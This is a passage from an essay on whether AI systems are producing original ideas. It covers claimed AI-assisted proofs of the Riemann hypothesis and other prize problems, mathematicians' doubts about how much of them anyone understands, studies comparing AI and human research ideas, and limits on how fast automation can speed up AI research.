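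The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that two independent groups expressed "full confidence" in it a day after Alpöge published it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) identifies them as the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its main mathematics library. Their work on Lean makes them well qualified to judge the code. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the Clay institute will take longer to judge the proof because its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

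AI is also making this kind of checking much faster. In September, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. By November, the company said they could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Another company, Axiom Math, translated the proof classifying finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, and reported 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. This is impressive progress on a task with a clear measure of success.

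### Whether the proofs contain new ideas

A pessimist can accept all these proofs and argue that the models combined known methods very quickly. Early evidence supports that description in some cases. In August, OpenAI published ten results from Astra and said that nobody had made progress on the main problems for at least a decade. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

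The Yang–Mills proof also extends work that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that Balaban's programme faced no obvious obstacle but was very complicated, and that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. On this account, the AI supplied an enormous amount of skilled labour. Witten sees no comparable starting point for the mass gap and guesses that its solution is "pretty far off". Pessimists about AGI would make the same distinction between finishing a known programme and finding an approach where none exists. If an AI produced a good proof of the mass gap in the next few years, that would be strong evidence against their view.

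Other researchers were close to some of the same results. Before the Navier–Stokes announcement, mathematicians widely expected that problem to be the next prize problem to be solved. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed out their own milestone result on the Unique Games Conjecture as rumours spread that an AI had proved it. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems. These races resemble Merton's simultaneous discoveries, with the AI as one of several researchers close to the same result.

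Some results fit that picture less well. In October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a claim from 1999 that no algorithm can solve a certain logic problem much faster than the known ones. Hundreds of papers had assumed it was true. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reports in *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* that the experts studying the proof include two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, and that they stress their involvement does not certify the result. If the proof holds, a model found an algorithm where experts had mostly stopped expecting one.

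Mathematicians also praised the ideas in the May result on unit distances. One, quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, credited the AI with "ingenious ideas" as well as the ability to carry them out.

The October release contains a more ambiguous case. One paper concludes that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, whose positions determine how primes are spread, cannot lie in the outer quarter of the strip where they might be. Previously, mathematicians could exclude only a thin, narrowing sliver. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis. The paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after some are filtered out, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

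Demski had predicted that models working on harder proofs would start to invent useful abstractions because they needed them. A new sieve is a modest example of this. But it is far from a concept like natural selection, which changes the questions people ask, and pessimists could reasonably wait for something closer to that.

Claude's share in the claimed Riemann proof is difficult to judge. Alpöge began with a 1969 argument for a simpler version of the problem, but that argument relied on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. By his account, he replaced the technique with a series of transformations, and Claude determined how many were needed. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and says it "far outpaced" him near the end, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. But he isn't yet an expert in those steps,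 and he warned that his account of them might make no sense. The machine-written draft is more than 250,000 pages long.

### Proofs that hardly anybody understands

These proofs are hard to read, which matters to the dispute because one of them might contain a new concept that readers have missed. The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of its proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found the AI's paper full of unclear passages and references to earlier work whose relevance it didn't explain. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard made a similar complaint about the Navier–Stokes proof.

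In April, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) explained in *The fall of the theorem economy* why this might matter more than the number of theorems. He quotes William Thurston's view that mathematics exists to produce clarity and understanding. The theorem Bessis ranks as his own second best takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminary ideas are right, so the achievement lies in arriving at those ideas. A system could be superhuman at proving stated theorems without ever doing that kind of work.

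In September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, warned in an open letter that AI companies could close off lines of inquiry by using open problems as tests, without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues had signed the letter by early October. Terence Tao, another medallist, argued in a lecture that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

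Their argument is about what mathematics is for, and it doesn't show that AI lacks ideas. People might find the missing understanding once they rewrite the proofs, as Alpöge intends to do. A better test is whether mathematicians later take a definition or a method from an AI proof and use it on unrelated problems. If they do, the AI has created the kind of thing Benson-Tilsen had in mind. There are early signs of this. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the unit-distance result has already inspired other work, and Leech and colleagues point to a paper that follows up the result on zeros. But a mathematician can build on a theorem without taking any new concept from its proof, and a few months is too short a time to tell.

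Benson-Tilsen predicted in 2025 that language models probably would not invent many concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians. That prediction has therefore not been proved wrong, but it looks less likely to hold than when he made it. His "missing update" argument is that a surprising success may only show how little general intelligence the task needed. This is plausible for Yang–Mills if Witten is right, but harder to maintain for a result that specialists thought was out of reach.

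### Who chooses the question

People posed nearly all of the problems that AI systems have solved, often decades earlier, and chose which ones to give the systems. Generations of researchers have agreed that a conjecture still open after 50 years is precise, important and possibly within reach, but anyone looking for a new kind of learning algorithm has no such agreement to guide them.

OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. A problem becomes much more promising to work on once it is known that somebody has solved a similar one. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that the two men accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denied.

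A dispute about a biological discovery raised the same question. On 23 September, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then said that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If the group is right, its members had done much of the work of choosing what to study before Claude was involved. The case would then show that AI is useful to biologists, which few people doubt, but provide little evidence about whether it can find a promising subject by itself.

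### What happens when somebody tries the ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford, offers a more controlled comparison of AI and human ideas. More than 100 researchers wrote ideas or reviewed them without knowing which came from a language model. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as slightly less feasible but more novel, with an average novelty score of 5.64 on a ten-point scale, against 4.84 for the human ideas.

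The same three researchers then tested whether the ideas worked. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), they randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours carrying one out and writing a short paper. In a new round of blind reviews, both the AI's ideas and the human ideas scored lower than before, but the AI's scores fell much further. The AI's ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

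A proposal can therefore look original mainly because nobody has tried it, and a model that has read very widely is good at producing plausible combinations of existing ideas. The human researchers may have had a better sense of what would work. These experiments covered a narrow area of research and used models from 2024, long before the systems that produced the mathematical results, so they are better evidence about how to test AI ideas than about how good those ideas are now.

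In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could carry a research project through to its conclusion. They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 questions from unpublished machine learning papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering on two projects themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

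Two projects are a small sample, and authors may judge a machine's attempt to redo their work harshly. Still, the agents failed where Benson-Tilsen would expect. They could write and run the experiments, where errors show up quickly, but did not produce conclusions that experts accepted. A model working in mathematics can use Lean to check whether it has finished a proof, but no program can check whether an agent has learned something interesting about machine learning.

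### Research automation inside AI companies

AI companies have the most experience using AI for AI research, but outsiders can't easily check what they report. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work. Anthropic calls the measure its R&D Automation Index and acknowledges using its own models to make the ratings.

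The same month, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled person a few days. Under this definition, the system solves stated problems and improves methods, while people still set the priorities and choose the questions. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to intervene.

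Both companies benefit from appearing close to automating research, and the share of work done by AI is hard to define. If an engineer who used to run ten experiments a week now asks Claude to run another 90, Claude runs 90% of the experiments. But the research may have sped up only a little if the extra experiments are the least useful ones. The date of AGI depends on whether progress itself has accelerated.

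The evidence that AI is accelerating AI research is weaker than the automation figures suggest. Anthropic looked for a sustained twofold acceleration in its progress and did not find one, although METR's more subjective estimate in November was that Anthropic's pace had about doubled. Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) considered the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research "not currently strong enough" to sustain a runaway acceleration. Ramez Naam, who had doubted in his earlier essay that AI would improve itself explosively, argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that OpenAI's models had shown flat results on real research tasks from inside the company.

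A simple calculation shows why a large amount of automation can have a small effect. If AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it instantly, and people must still do the rest at their old speed, research becomes at most 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) times as fast:

| Share of the work AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
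| 99% | 100 times |

If Anthropic's 26% measured a share of working time, AI could speed up work by at most about a third, so the lack of a sustained doubling would be no surprise. The index may not measure time, and AI also helps with work it doesn't lead, so the true speed-up could be larger. But the table also supports optimists, because going from 80% to 90% adds far more speed than going from nothing to 26%. Slow acceleration so far is therefore poor evidence that it will stay slow.

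### When cheap effort shortens the wait

In the economists' model of research, the effect of extra effort depends on how well researchers can use it. AI makes some kinds of effort extremely easy to obtain, so how soon AGI arrives now depends partly on which kinds of effort any missing advances require.

If finding an advance mainly takes many attempts, the wait could shrink a great deal. For an advance that would come once every nine years on average, the period Alexander used for the transformer, ten times as many equally good attempts would cut the average wait to about 11 months. Witten's remark about ten Balabans describes a problem of this kind, and Demski's professor with a neglected design for a thinking machine has a similar one.

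If half of those nine years goes to experiments that AI can't speed up, and AI makes everything else ten times as fast, the wait is about five years. If experiments take up 90% of the time, it is still more than eight. Experiments probably limit AI research more than they limit mathematics. A model can test a proof in Lean for a few hundred dollars, but a small, cheap trial of the transformer would have understated its advantage over older networks, which grew with scale. A company with a million new ideas for learning algorithms would still have to decide which ones to test in a large training run.

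Making that decision well takes judgement, which may be the scarcest input. In the follow-up study by Si and colleagues, expert reviewers preferred AI ideas that later turned out no better than the human ones. If neither people nor AI systems can recognise a promising idea before trying it, producing more ideas mostly adds to the number waiting to be tested. AI systems could still help by making each experiment cheaper, or by learning from thousands of past experiments which kinds of idea fail.

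Epoch AI's extra attempts on the Erdős problems show that repetition can help with some problems but not others. Astra solved three of its five problems only in the extra attempts, and failed at least once on each of them. It made 172 attempts on the problems it never solved. Most of the later progress on the list came from other solvers, especially OpenAI's unreleased model, which suggests that a better model helped more than another attempt with the same one.

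Optimists expect each new model to be able to solve more problems, including how to design its successor. Pessimists can accept this for problems with a clear test of success but doubt it for discoveries that nobody can describe in advance. Several mathematical proofs in 2026 have made the pessimists' position harder to defend, because they surprised the people who knew those problems best. But no AI system has yet shown that it can work out what is missing from a field that lacks a well-posed question, and then supply it.
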